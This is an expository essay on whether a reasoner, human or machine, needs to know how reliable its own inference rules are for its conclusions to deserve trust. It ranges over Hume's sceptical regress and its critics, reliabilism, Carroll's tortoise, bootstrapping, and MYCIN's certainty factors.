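# Trustworthy reasoning and a system's knowledge of how reliable its own rules are

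## The argument and the terms it needs

A person or a machine reasons by using rules to get from what it already accepts to something new, as when a doctor goes from symptoms to a diagnosis or a theorem prover goes from axioms to a theorem. Some rules go wrong rarely, some often, and many only in particular circumstances. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked what a reasoner has to know about its own rules before anyone should trust its conclusions. One answer is that it has to know how reliable those rules are, so reasoning about the rules becomes part of reasoning with them. David Hume gave a well-known version of this argument in the eighteenth century. The argument is now relevant to language models. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that their confidence largely follows how hard a question is for models in general.

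### Terms

A rule is any repeatable way of getting from claims a system already holds to a new conclusion. Rules include the inference rules of logic, if-then rules such as "If the pavement is wet in the morning, it rained in the night", and habits of inference that a person or a program has picked up from examples. A rule's reliability is how often it gives true conclusions from true inputs in a stated range of situations. The pavement rule might be right on 95 out of 100 wet mornings on a quiet residential street, but on only 30 out of 100 outside a fish market where the stallholders hose down the stones before dawn.

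A rule is sound if it is perfectly reliable, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. "The museum closes on Mondays" and "today is Monday" together imply that the museum is closed today, and no other fact can make that inference invalid. A sound rule can still lead to a false conclusion if a premise is false, for example if the museum changed its hours last week and now opens on Mondays.

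Calibration is the match between how confident predictions are and how often they come true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can also be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Someone adding up a restaurant bill is reasoning at the object level, about the subject matter. If they remember that they tend to forget the carried digit, and so add the column again, they are also reasoning at the meta level, about their own reasoning. The psychologists Ackerman and Thompson (2017) make the same distinction between object-level processes, which do the basic work of perceiving, remembering and deciding, and meta-level processes, which monitor that work and allocate effort to it.

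"Meta-reasoning" covers two activities, which Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, call control and monitoring. Control means deciding how much to compute. Their example is a planner that always has a current best plan and can keep improving it, so at every moment it must either act or keep thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts an older method for making this choice, from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The method estimates how much each possible computation would improve the eventual decision, subtracts a penalty for the time or energy it would use, performs the computation with the highest net value, and stops when none has a positive net value. Monitoring means watching the reasoning itself, which includes judging how far to trust the result.

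An estimate of how far to trust one's reasoning can guide the decision to continue it. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) measured a language model's confidence partway through competition mathematics problems and found that further reasoning helped most where confidence was low and on average added little where it was high. A timer that stops deliberation after ten minutes also controls reasoning, but without estimating trust. From here on, meta-reasoning means judging how far one's own rules and conclusions deserve trust.

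### The argument

1. An argument gives its conclusion no more support than the rules in it can carry.
2. Rules differ in reliability, and the same rule is more reliable in some situations than in others.
3. A system that does not know how reliable its rules are in the situation at hand cannot set the right confidence in a conclusion, cannot tell when to abstain (that is, decline to answer), and cannot choose well between conclusions that conflict.
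4. So a system's conclusions deserve trust only if it has this knowledge.

Premise 1 is about whether a conclusion is supported, not whether it is true. A bad rule can produce a true conclusion, and a second, independent argument can support a conclusion that the first did not. Thinking about fish markets makes Premise 2 hard to deny. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, add that even good rules of thumb conflict. They imagine a cardiologist who holds both "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" and meets a patient whose history a junior colleague knows better than she does. Neither rule settles which rule she should follow.

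The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and cases of conflict show why. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) describes two friends, Smith and Jones, whom you regard as equally reliable. One tells you that it is raining outside and the other that it is sunny. Pollock thinks that, with no other evidence, you should believe neither. He thinks a medical program with equally good evidence for two diseases should also accept neither diagnosis, because treating the patient for the wrong disease could do grave harm. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock changes one detail. If Jones is significantly more reliable than Smith, it seems you should believe Jones, even though only your knowledge of the sources has changed. Turning this into a general procedure proved difficult. Pollock gave up his 1995 account of how arguments of unequal strength interact, and had not yet implemented the successor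 he proposed in 2002.

Premise 3 still has a gap. Suppose a system attaches 90% confidence to everything, and its rules are right 90% of the time. It is well calibrated even though it knows nothing about its rules. It may have been lucky, or an engineer may have measured the rules and set the number. "Cannot" therefore has to mean "cannot, except by luck or with somebody else's help", and the second exception matters a great deal.

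### A chain of ten steps

Small differences in reliability become large ones when conclusions feed into further conclusions. If each of N steps has an error rate of ε, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − ε)^N. For ten steps, that chance is about 90% (0.904) if each step is right 99% of the time, but only about 60% (0.599) if each is right 95% of the time. A reasoner who cannot tell a 99% rule from a 95% rule therefore doesn't know which of these chances applies to the whole chain.

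*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula and the two assumptions needed to apply it to right answers: the steps fail independently, and the answer is right if and only if every step is right. Real reasoning chains often violate both assumptions.

If errors are not independent, the error rate of each step no longer determines how often the whole chain is correct. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each correct 95% of the time. If all ten fail on the same occasions, the chain is correct 95% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same occasion, half of all chains contain an error. Any rate from 50% to 95% is possible. For a given error rate per step, clustered errors therefore leave more chains free of mistakes, because more of the mistakes fall in chains that already contain one.

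How much this matters depends on how strongly errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports errors in 3.1% of steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% of steps that follow a wrong one. If only the preceding step matters, these rates imply an overall error rate of roughly 3.3% and about a 73% chance that a ten-step chain is flawless. With independent steps and the same overall rate, the chance would be about 72%, so the nearly threefold rise in the error rate after a mistake changes the result here by only about one percentage point. It is safer to use each step's error rate given that every earlier step was right, because multiplying the corresponding chances of success doesn't require assuming independence.

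The other assumption fails whenever a wrong step doesn't affect the final answer. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) records a case in which a model got an intermediate number wrong, but a later step took a minimum, so the error made no difference. Similarly, a shopper who gets too high a total for the more expensive of two baskets will still name the right price for the cheaper one. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 pieces of reasoning by five language models, and used another model to judge which steps were wrong. In the models trained for long reasoning, most wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. The 90% and 60% are therefore the chances that every step is right, and the chance of a right answer can be higher. In a mathematical proof, however, one wrong step that the rest depends on invalidates the proof, even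 if the theorem is true.

Pollock objects to multiplying at all. His example is a pollster who is 99% sure of each of 100 recorded replies. Multiplying makes her only 37% sure of the complete tally, so she could not justifiably report it, which Pollock finds absurd. If the tally is 79 out of 100, one can answer that she should be very sure of "about 79" and less sure of exactly 79, which does not seem absurd.

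Pollock's more technical point is harder to dismiss. Any deductive rule that really needs two or more premises can yield a conclusion less probable than every one of them. So if confidence behaves like probability, a reasoner applying even a sound rule to uncertain premises has to work out how confident to be in the conclusion. Pollock thinks this refutes the probabilistic view, because a reasoner with just 300 beliefs could need about 10^90 separate conditional probabilities. Anyone who keeps the view has reason to think that tracking confidence should be part of reasoning, but also has to accept that no reasoner can track all of it.

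### The red lamp

The discussion so far has treated a rule's reliability as a number that could be looked up in advance, but it often changes during reasoning. In an example from Pollock, an object looks red, so you conclude that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, and that red lamps make things of other colors look red too. Pollock points out that this information removes your reason for thinking the object is red without giving you any reason to think it isn't. He calls such information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a reliable friend telling you that the object is white.

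Suppose a bin holds 50 red shirts and 50 white ones. In white light only the red shirts look red, so the rule "if it looks red, it is red" is always right. Under the red lamp all 100 look red, and the rule is right half the time. Learning about the lamp should lower your confidence that a red-looking shirt is red from near certainty to 50%, which is where it was before you looked. The shirt looks the same, but knowledge about the rule has changed the object-level conclusion.

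The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* reports that philosophers disagree about whether the lamp has this effect if you never hear of it. Some say the fact about the light defeats the belief, while others say the believer's own state of mind does, such as a belief that the light is coloured. On the first view, a shopper who knows nothing of the lamp has already lost her justification, and a designer or a bystander may be the only one in a position to notice.

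A sceptic can also doubt that the reasoning involves a meta-level. *Review of Metareasoning*, which discusses a book of papers edited by Cox and Raja, describes one contributor's example of a robot that expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. The contributor holds that without a meta-level the robot would take the cupboard for a very small office. The reviewer replies that correcting the robot's expectation is ordinary belief update. The same reply applies to the shirt example. If the reasoner treats the colour of the lamp as one more fact about the shop, the probabilities come out right without any mention of levels. That seems correct, but it does not defeat the argument, because the reasoner still needs to know how the lamp bears on the step from looking red to being red, whether or not we call that knowledge meta-level.

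### How much the argument demands

The weakest version of the argument concludes that knowledge of reliability is useful. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of research on chess, states that an adviser that gives strong recommendations but cannot identify when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. Few people would dispute that. The "may" is needed because a brilliant adviser with no sense of its limits can still be more useful than a mediocre one with perfect calibration.

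A stronger claim is that someone must know how reliable the system's rules are, whether that is the designer, the user or the system itself. A kitchen thermometer that reads two degrees high has no knowledge of its own error, but a cook who knows about the error can subtract two degrees and get the right temperature. Pocket calculators likewise deserve trust because engineers tested them. The numbered premises support a claim this strong if premise 3 is about whoever sets the confidence.

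The strongest claim is that the system itself must know how reliable its rules are, as part of the same reasoning that produces its conclusions. The thermometer is a counterexample if the claim covers every system, so the claim needs a further premise that reliability changes in ways nobody outside the system can follow in time. The cook can correct a constant error in the thermometer, but not one that comes and goes while she is out of the kitchen. Similarly, someone sorting shirts under the lamp can find out about the lamp, while the maker of a colour sensor, years earlier, could at best have foreseen that lamps vary. The strongest claim is therefore most plausible for systems that work unsupervised in changing conditions, and least plausible for calculators.

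Two papers from 2008 support the idea that object-level and meta-level reasoning belong together. Morbini and Schubert (2008), in *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning*, describe EPILOG, a program that answers questions about the world and about itself by logical inference. To work out its age, EPILOG combines a stored birth date, the current time and a general rule about ages. To determine whether it knows something, it starts a second round of question answering inside the first, using the same machinery. Morbini and Schubert write that the two levels "cooperate seamlessly". The levels differ only in what the knowledge describes, such as pigs or an attempt to prove something about pigs.

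Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta*, goes further with active logic, a formalism in which each inference takes a moment of time, during which the system checks what it had inferred a moment before. If it finds P and "if P then Q", it adds Q. If it finds P and not-P, it adds a note that a contradiction occurred at that moment. Both are the same kind of inference step, and Perlis remarks that only people trained to look for two levels see two levels here.

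These systems show that one mechanism can do both jobs, but not that both jobs require the same mechanism. Neither paper gives its system a measure of how often its rules yield true conclusions. EPILOG's self-knowledge is mostly about what it knows, and Morbini and Schubert describe its handling of "usually" and "probably" as basic. A recorded contradiction shows that some rule or input has failed, but not which one. For practical engineering, Perlis proposes a separate module, the metacognitive loop, which compares what a system expected with what it observed and recommends a repair. He thinks this module can work without much information about the system it monitors. If he is right, a monitor that takes no part in the reasoning could do a fair amount of the checking.

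## Hume's regress: checking the checker without end

If a system must know how reliable its rules are before its conclusions deserve trust, it presumably has to find out by reasoning. Its estimate of its own reliability is then another conclusion, and the rule that produced it could be faulty too. Anyone who asked for a check on the original reasoning seems bound to ask for a check on the check, and so on. David Hume pursued this regress in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 1, Part 4, Section 1 (titled *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason* in the Standard Ebooks edition). He concluded that a person who kept reasoning this way would end up believing nothing.

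### From proof to probability

Hume begins with mathematics. He grants that its rules never fail, but says that people make mistakes when they apply them. So each time we reason, we must make a second judgment about how reliable we are as reasoners, based on "a kind of history of all the instances" in which our understanding has been right or has misled us. Someone who gets 1 in 20 long divisions wrong should be about 95% sure of the next answer, even though the method is sound.

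Merchants, Hume observes, seldom rely on the certainty of numbers, or on the accountant's skill alone. They get extra security from the way they lay out the accounts. He probably has double-entry bookkeeping in mind, in which every transaction goes into two columns and the totals have to agree. Suppose an accountant makes one slip in every 1,000 additions. If the slips are independent, the chance of a ledger with 500 additions containing none is 0.999^500, or about 61%. When two separately calculated totals agree, a slip in one of them can survive only if another slip happens to match it, which is much rarer. (A wrong figure copied into both columns will survive too.)

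Hume thinks even the smallest sums are only probable. A long addition is a series of additions of two numbers, so if each of those were certain, the total would be certain too, but it isn't. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, points out that truths we grasp at once, without calculating, may not be subject to calculation errors. He accepts the argument for real calculations, and up to this point it is hard to fault.

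In these examples, checking usually makes people more confident. Hume describes a mathematician who grows surer of a proof each time he checks it, surer still when his friends approve it, and surest when the learned world applauds. But in the second half of the argument, checking only makes people less confident, and Hume says little about why.

### The doubt about the doubt

Hume gives no example of the regress itself. Lolordo (2000), in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, suggests someone who sees a certain kind of cloud and infers that rain is coming. Applied to her, Hume's steps go like this:

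1. The subject is uncertain, because such clouds don't always bring rain.
2. The observer is fallible, so she asks how often she has been right when reading the sky this way.
3. Her answer could be wrong, so she asks how good she is at estimating her own record.
4. That answer could be wrong as well, so she needs another estimate, and the series never ends.

Hume claims that each of these judgments weakens her belief in the rain, even those in her favour, because each is only probable. He says a quantity that shrinks forever must shrink to nothing, so the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

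Hume writes that nobody ever sincerely held such a view, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After the second step or so, the mind strains, its ideas grow faint, and further doubts lose their force. He concludes that belief must be closer to a feeling, because if it were purely a product of reasoning, it would have destroyed itself. But he also says that a person who goes on believing can find no error in the argument. If he is right about that, only our limited attention keeps the argument from destroying our beliefs, and a tireless reasoner would not have that protection.

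### How far down, and in which direction?

In *Skepticism about Reasoning*, Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) find three gaps in the argument, which they call the problems of relevance, quantity and direction.

The problem of relevance is that Hume needs to explain how a doubt several levels up should change the cloud-watcher's confidence that it will rain. The conjunction "It will rain, and I judged that well, and I judged my judging well" does become less probable with every clause, because the probabilities multiply as they do along a ten-step chain of inference. But Hume's claim was about the rain, not the whole conjunction, and whether it rains doesn't depend on whether she misjudges her own record.

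The problem of quantity is that endless decreases need not add up to a total loss. Suppose confidence in a belief starts at 0.95 and successive reflections lower it by 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, each decrease half the one before. Confidence falls to 0.85, 0.80, 0.775 and 0.7625, but it never drops below 0.75, because the decreases never total more than 0.20. Roush and colleagues note that mathematicians of Hume's time knew about such series, and suspect that Hume assumed equal decreases, for which he gives no reason.

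Hume's unusual scale for measuring belief makes no difference here. Millican shows that Hume's zero means having no opinion either way, which is 0.5 on the modern scale. With *p* favourable cases and *n* unfavourable ones, Hume's figure is (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*), so 95 hits and 5 misses give 0.90. On that scale, the belief in the example falls from 0.90 towards 0.50 and never reaches zero.

Thomas Reid raised the point about infinite series against Hume in 1785. Millican reports Robert Fogelin's reply that Hume needs only a chance of error that never falls below some minimum, and he finds it reasonable. If every doubt removed 1% of the remaining confidence, about 37% of the original confidence would be left after a hundred doubts and almost none after a thousand. But a fixed chance of error doesn't imply a correction of fixed size. If someone is as likely to have set her record two points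 too high as two points too low, she has no reason to change her estimate.

That is the problem of direction. A person who might be wrong might be too confident or not confident enough. Let R be the claim that she reasoned well about X. After doubting her reasoning, her confidence in X should be

P₁(X) = P₀(X | R) · P₁(R) + P₀(X | not R) · P₁(not R),

where P₀ is her confidence before the doubt and P₁ her confidence after it. In words, she averages what she should believe if she reasoned well and what she should believe if she didn't, weighted by how likely each is. Roush and colleagues work through two cases. In one she starts at 0.9, is 80% sure that she reasoned well, and thinks that if she blundered the right figure is 0.6. Her new confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84. In the other she starts at 0.8, is 70% sure that she reasoned well, and thinks that any mistake made her too cautious,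 so that the right figure would be 0.95. Then she gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.845, and doubting her own reasoning has made her more confident.

A defender of Hume might answer that people mostly err by being too sure of themselves, and often they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions research finding that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. But that is an empirical finding about eyewitnesses, whereas Hume claimed that "all the rules of logic" require the loss of confidence.

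Roush and colleagues also use Hume's principle against him. Suppose that reflecting on our fallibility should always make us a little less sure of whatever we have just concluded. At her second doubt, the cloud-watcher concluded that she should trust her forecast less. Her third doubt should make her less sure of that conclusion, which restores some of her confidence that it will rain. Her confidence then alternately falls and rises, and nobody can tell where it will settle without knowing the size of each change.

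### The re-calibration rule

Hume's advice to consult our record can still become a usable rule. Roush and colleagues offer this one: if you believe X to degree q, and you judge that X is true with probability r when you come to believe it to that degree in this way, then change your degree of belief to r. In symbols,

P_new(X) = P_old(X | P_old(X) = q and PR(X | P_old(X) = q) = r) = r,

where P is a degree of belief and PR is an objective probability, such as a long-run frequency.

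*Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel, when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Suppose she was 95% sure, but her records show that only 80% of the diagnoses she made with that much confidence after a sleepless night were right. She should then lower her confidence to 80%. But she can also check the correction itself. If 88% of the diagnoses she marked down to 80% in this way were right, she has been overcorrecting and should go up to 88%; if only 70% were, she should go down to 70%.

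The rule rests on the principle, accepted in some form by most philosophers, that your confidence in something should match what you take its objective probability to be. It also answers the problem of relevance. Each use of the rule gives the doctor a new degree of belief about the embolism, and any further reflection is about how well *that* degree of belief tracks the truth, so she never has to form beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. If the diagnoses she holds at 80% are right 80% of the time, the rule leaves her confidence at 80%.

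Hume's third doubt arises when the doctor isn't sure of her record. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability, using the same kind of weighted average. If the doctor thinks it equally likely that her true success rate is 75%, 80% or 85%, the average is 80%, and her confidence doesn't change. Being unsure of an estimate of reliability doesn't by itself lower the estimate. For anyone who accepts that confidence should behave like probability, this seems a decisive reply to the claim that even a favourable verdict must weaken the original belief.

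The re-calibration rule departs from the standard theory of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite Philip Dawid's 1982 result that a forecaster who obeys the standard rules of probability must not revise her forecasts because of a finite track record, however strongly it suggests that she is miscalibrated. The standard theory is incomplete if a weather forecaster can't learn from a thousand bad forecasts, and the re-calibration rule is one way to let her do so.

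It works less well for mathematics, where Hume started. In standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has probability 1 and every mathematical falsehood has probability 0. So a person who is 95% sure of her answer to a long division is breaking the axioms, and she still breaks them if she lowers her confidence to 80%. Roush and colleagues suggest tolerating this, since nobody knows all of logic, but they admit the idea needs much more work.

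### Does anyone have to keep going?

So far Hume's critics have followed the regress to see where it leads, but Millican asks why anybody should start it. He imagines having to solve a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost him $1,000, and someone offers to insure him against a mistake. He has solved 95% of such equations correctly, so a fair price for the insurance is $50. The offer gives him a good reason to think about his own reliability.

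If he doubts the 95%, Millican says, he should go back to his old marked exercises and count again. Estimating how reliable he is at estimating his reliability helps only if he has a record of those estimates too. If he has priced such insurance many times, and later feedback showed that he always put his success rate three points too high, he should use 92% and pay up to $80. His answer to the equation stays the same, since a solution that is 92% likely to be right is far better than any alternative.

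At the next level he would need a record of how well he corrects his estimates of his own success rate, and almost nobody has one. Without it, Millican argues, a further judgment is speculation and gives him no reason to change anything. Hume told us to judge our faculties by their track record. By that standard, endless self-doubt is a very bad method, since it would make us give up beliefs that are right more than 90% of the time.

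Millican also considers a computer program that solves equations at one level and, at a second level, checks the answers by a different method and keeps statistics. A third level would have to judge those checks using only the same mathematical methods, unless someone supplied correct answers from outside. He adds that a faulty third level would not make the lower two less accurate.

David Stove called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Owen's *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes that verdict as extreme but not untypical. But Millican counts a clear majority of those who have written about the argument in recent decades as at least partly sympathetic. One of them, Ted Morris, whom Millican quotes, argued in 1989 that a reflective person has no principled place to stop checking. He reasoned that if your first judgment needed checking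 because you are fallible, the check needs checking for the same reason, and stopping after the first check is "sheer dogmatism" unless something makes that check infallible.

Lolordo defends Hume differently, arguing that his critics misunderstand what he means by probability. For Hume, she says, probable reasoning passes along a chain of ideas, and a belief is an idea with a certain force and liveliness, which fades as the chain gets longer. When the cloud-watcher stops to consider her own reliability, she adds a link between the clouds and the rain. The longer chain weakens her belief even if she judges herself reliable, which explains why Hume thought that a favourable verdict must still reduce confidence. This may well be what he meant.

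It is less successful as a defence of the argument. If the loss is a fact about how vividness fades, it doesn't show that the cloud-watcher *ought* to expect rain any less, and Lolordo asks what authority the argument would then have. It also fails as a prediction about people, as Hume admits, because we do go on believing. Morris's challenge is harder, but Millican has a principled reason to stop where the evidence runs out. A doctor with no record of how well she corrects her corrections can still be wrong, but she has no evidence for correcting them further.

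Millican thinks Hume came to see the problem. The regress does not appear in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* of 1748, where Hume recommends starting from clear principles, moving carefully and reviewing one's conclusions often. This is closer to what his merchants did, since they improved the accounts by comparing totals, without anyone having to estimate how well the accountant could judge his own skill.

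### Does a thermometer need to know?

Both Hume and Roush assume that a reasoner should have some view of its own reliability. Reliabilists deny that it needs one. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces a related comparison to David Armstrong. In 1973 he likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, which a thermometer can do without any information about its own reliability.

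If Goldman is right, Hume's regress never starts. On his theory, a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs, such as one that comes from sight, is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. A belief reached by inference is justified if the premises are justified and the inference usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Neither condition requires the believer to have checked anything, so the claim that a system's conclusions deserve trust only if it knows how reliable its rules are would be false.

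*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) explains a drawback of this approach. Whether a process is reliable depends on what the world is like, and a person usually can't find that out by introspection. In a world full of mirages, eyesight would be unreliable. Two people could therefore have exactly the same experiences and form the same beliefs, but only one would be justified, which makes justification partly a matter of luck.

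Two well-known stories are meant to show that reliability isn't enough for knowledge or justification. In Keith Lehrer's (1990), a surgeon secretly puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, has no idea why, and accepts the thought without checking. In Laurence BonJour's (1980), Norman is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against clairvoyance. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, and BonJour denies that Norman's belief is justified. Both men are reliable, but a sensible person would want to know where such thoughts were coming from.

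Reliabilists have several answers. Goldman later suggested that people carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, drawn up from experience, and judge a belief by checking how it was formed against these lists. Clairvoyance sounds like extrasensory perception, which is on most people's bad list, so we judge Norman harshly even when we're told that his power works. Jack Lyons instead adds a condition that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system, such as eyesight, that developed through a mixture of learning and inborn constraints and whose workings aren't open to introspection. Readers tend to assume that Norman's gift is new, perhaps the result of an accident, in which case it fails this condition. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about keeping reliability and adding a requirement about the believer's evidence.

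Goldman's lists explain why we distrust Norman, but they don't settle whether we should. An official who had compared a thousand of Norman's beliefs with the President's diary would be right to rely on him, but Norman hasn't seen the comparison and has no reason to rely on himself. Similarly, Truetemp's surgeon has reasons to trust Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature that Truetemp lacks. Lehrer and BonJour therefore give good support for the claim that *somebody* needs to know how reliable a system is, but they show that the system itself needs this knowledge only when it has to decide on its own whether to act on its conclusions.

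Reliabilists also have trouble specifying which process produced a belief. Beddor asks why we should attribute his belief that there is a dog outside to vision rather than to vision of a living creature, in good light, on a Tuesday afternoon. Each description may have a different success rate. The same problem arises for the tired doctor, whose record could cover all her confident diagnoses, only those she made after sleepless nights, or only those of embolisms after sleepless nights. A narrower class fits her situation better but contains fewer cases.

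### Achilles and the tortoise

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll identified a problem with having a system store what it learns about its own rules as further statements, such as "this rule never fails", and reason from those.

Carroll's example comes from Euclid, but a museum works as well. The tortoise accepts that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, but not yet that the museum is closed today. Achilles says that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise asks him to write that down as a third premise and accepts it too, but then asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise can ask the same question after each new premise, so they never reach the conclusion.

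Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule as a premise. A rule is something a reasoner applies to the premises it holds, and adding more premises won't produce a conclusion unless the reasoner applies a rule to them. The tortoise's rule is sound and he agrees that it is, so the problem doesn't depend on uncertainty and would remain even if all of Hume's worries were resolved.

The same problem applies to the doctor's re-calibration rule. She can write down that the diagnoses she makes without sleep are right 80% of the time, and even that people in her position should lower their confidence to 80%. If she has no habit of acting on such notes, she will stay 95% confident. However much a system knows about its rules, it has to use some of them without first consulting a statement that they are good.

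### The fuel gauge

The other trap concerns where the record comes from. Jonathan Vogel (2000), in *Reliabilism Leveled*, describes a driver who trusts her fuel gauge but has never checked it. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then compares this conclusion with the reading and, because they match, decides that the gauge was right. She does this every day for months, never finds a mistake, and concludes that the gauge is very reliable.

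The test is clearly flawed, because a gauge stuck on "full" would also pass it. The probability of a perfect score is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so she learns nothing from the score. A real test can give different results for good and bad gauges. Suppose she compares the dial ten times with the amount of fuel it takes to fill the tank, and the two agree every time. A gauge that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing, and one that is right half the time has about a 0.1% chance. If those are the only two possibilities, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the good gauge by about 600.

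Philosophers call the driver's method bootstrapping, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists it among the four most discussed problems for reliabilism. If her gauge works, then on Goldman's theory her belief about the tank is justified even though she never checked the gauge. Her eyes are reliable, the deduction is valid, and generalizing from many cases is usually sound, so she seems to reach, with no effort, a justified belief that the gauge is reliable.

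A reliabilist can reply that the method as a whole is unreliable because it would pass any gauge, even a broken one. This is partly right, but in a town where nearly every car has a working gauge, the method would nearly always give the right answer. To rule it out, the reliabilist must require more than a high rate of true beliefs, for instance that the method would have given a different answer if the gauge had been broken.

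Stewart Cohen makes a similar point with only one step in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). A father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father tells him not to worry, because the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The last step is valid, but the father has given his son no reason to stop worrying about the lights.

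Hume's advice to look at the "history of all the instances" can go wrong in the same way. Millican notes that to count his past successes with quadratic equations, he needs to know which answers were right, and if he works that out himself he is only doing more algebra. Using a different method helps, as a second column of figures helps a merchant, because the two methods could have disagreed. Repeating the same steps will catch a careless slip but not a mistake in the method. In formal logic, Löb's theorem restricts how far a system can be used to certify its own reliability. The driver's problem is easier to solve because she can go to a petrol station. If she doubts the pump's meter, she will need something else to check it, perhaps an inspector with a measuring can, and she will have to trust the can or check that too.

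## MYCIN and Cyc: hand-written rules with notes on how far to trust them

The tired doctor could correct her confidence because she had a record of her past diagnoses. People who write rules by hand often have no such record, so they ask experts how far to trust each rule and store the answer beside it. A group at Stanford University did this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. Its latest version had about 500 rules, and all but about 60 carried a number called a certainty factor. This number ranges from −1, for evidence that rules a conclusion out, to +1, for evidence that proves it.

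### A number on each rule

Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who led the work on MYCIN, edited a 1984 book about it. One chapter, *Details of the Consultation System*, includes a rule for an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a violet stain that laboratories use to sort bacteria), rod-shaped and aerobic, then by this rule there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

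MYCIN needed only a little arithmetic to use these numbers. If a rule had several conditions, the program took the certainty of the weakest. It then multiplied that figure by the rule's own factor, so a premise held at 0.7 and a rule of 0.6 gave a conclusion held at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. When two rules with factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x).

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of certainty, and the second rule adds half of that.

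MYCIN treated any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or below as unknown and did not pursue the rule further. Two rules of 0.1 in favour of streptococcus therefore had no effect by themselves, since they combine to 0.19, but a third would bring the total to 0.27. The builders added the cut-off mainly to spare doctors pointless questions. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes how Jerry Wallis later extended the idea to whole chains of rules, using estimates of how far to trust the rules to decide when to stop reasoning. If the three rules linking a fact to a diagnosis have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, even a certain fact gives the diagnosis only 0.196, so the program needn't ask about it.

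MYCIN's formula for combining rules was itself a rule, but it had no certainty factor. The first version added up the evidence for a conclusion and subtracted the total evidence against it. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring the positive total to 0.999, and then one contrary rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off. This sometimes led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. Bill van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99. The fault was in the formula rather than in any expert's judgment of a medical rule, and the builders found it because they could recognise bad answers.

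### What the number measured

To get a certainty factor, the builders in effect asked an expert how much more strongly she would believe the conclusion after learning that the premises were true. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, gives an approximate translation into probabilities for evidence that supports a hypothesis h:

CF ≈ (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of h before the evidence e and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. A factor of 0.6 would take a disease from 10% to 64%, or from 50% to 80%. It is a measure of change, so it doesn't give the rule's reliability unless one also knows how common the disease was among the patients to begin with.

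Experts' certainty factors also reflected considerations other than the strength of the evidence. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered it. A factor of 0.2 could also mean either that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly definite 20%, or that the rule writer suspected a connection but was only 20% sure of it. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that certainty factors are better understood as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion.

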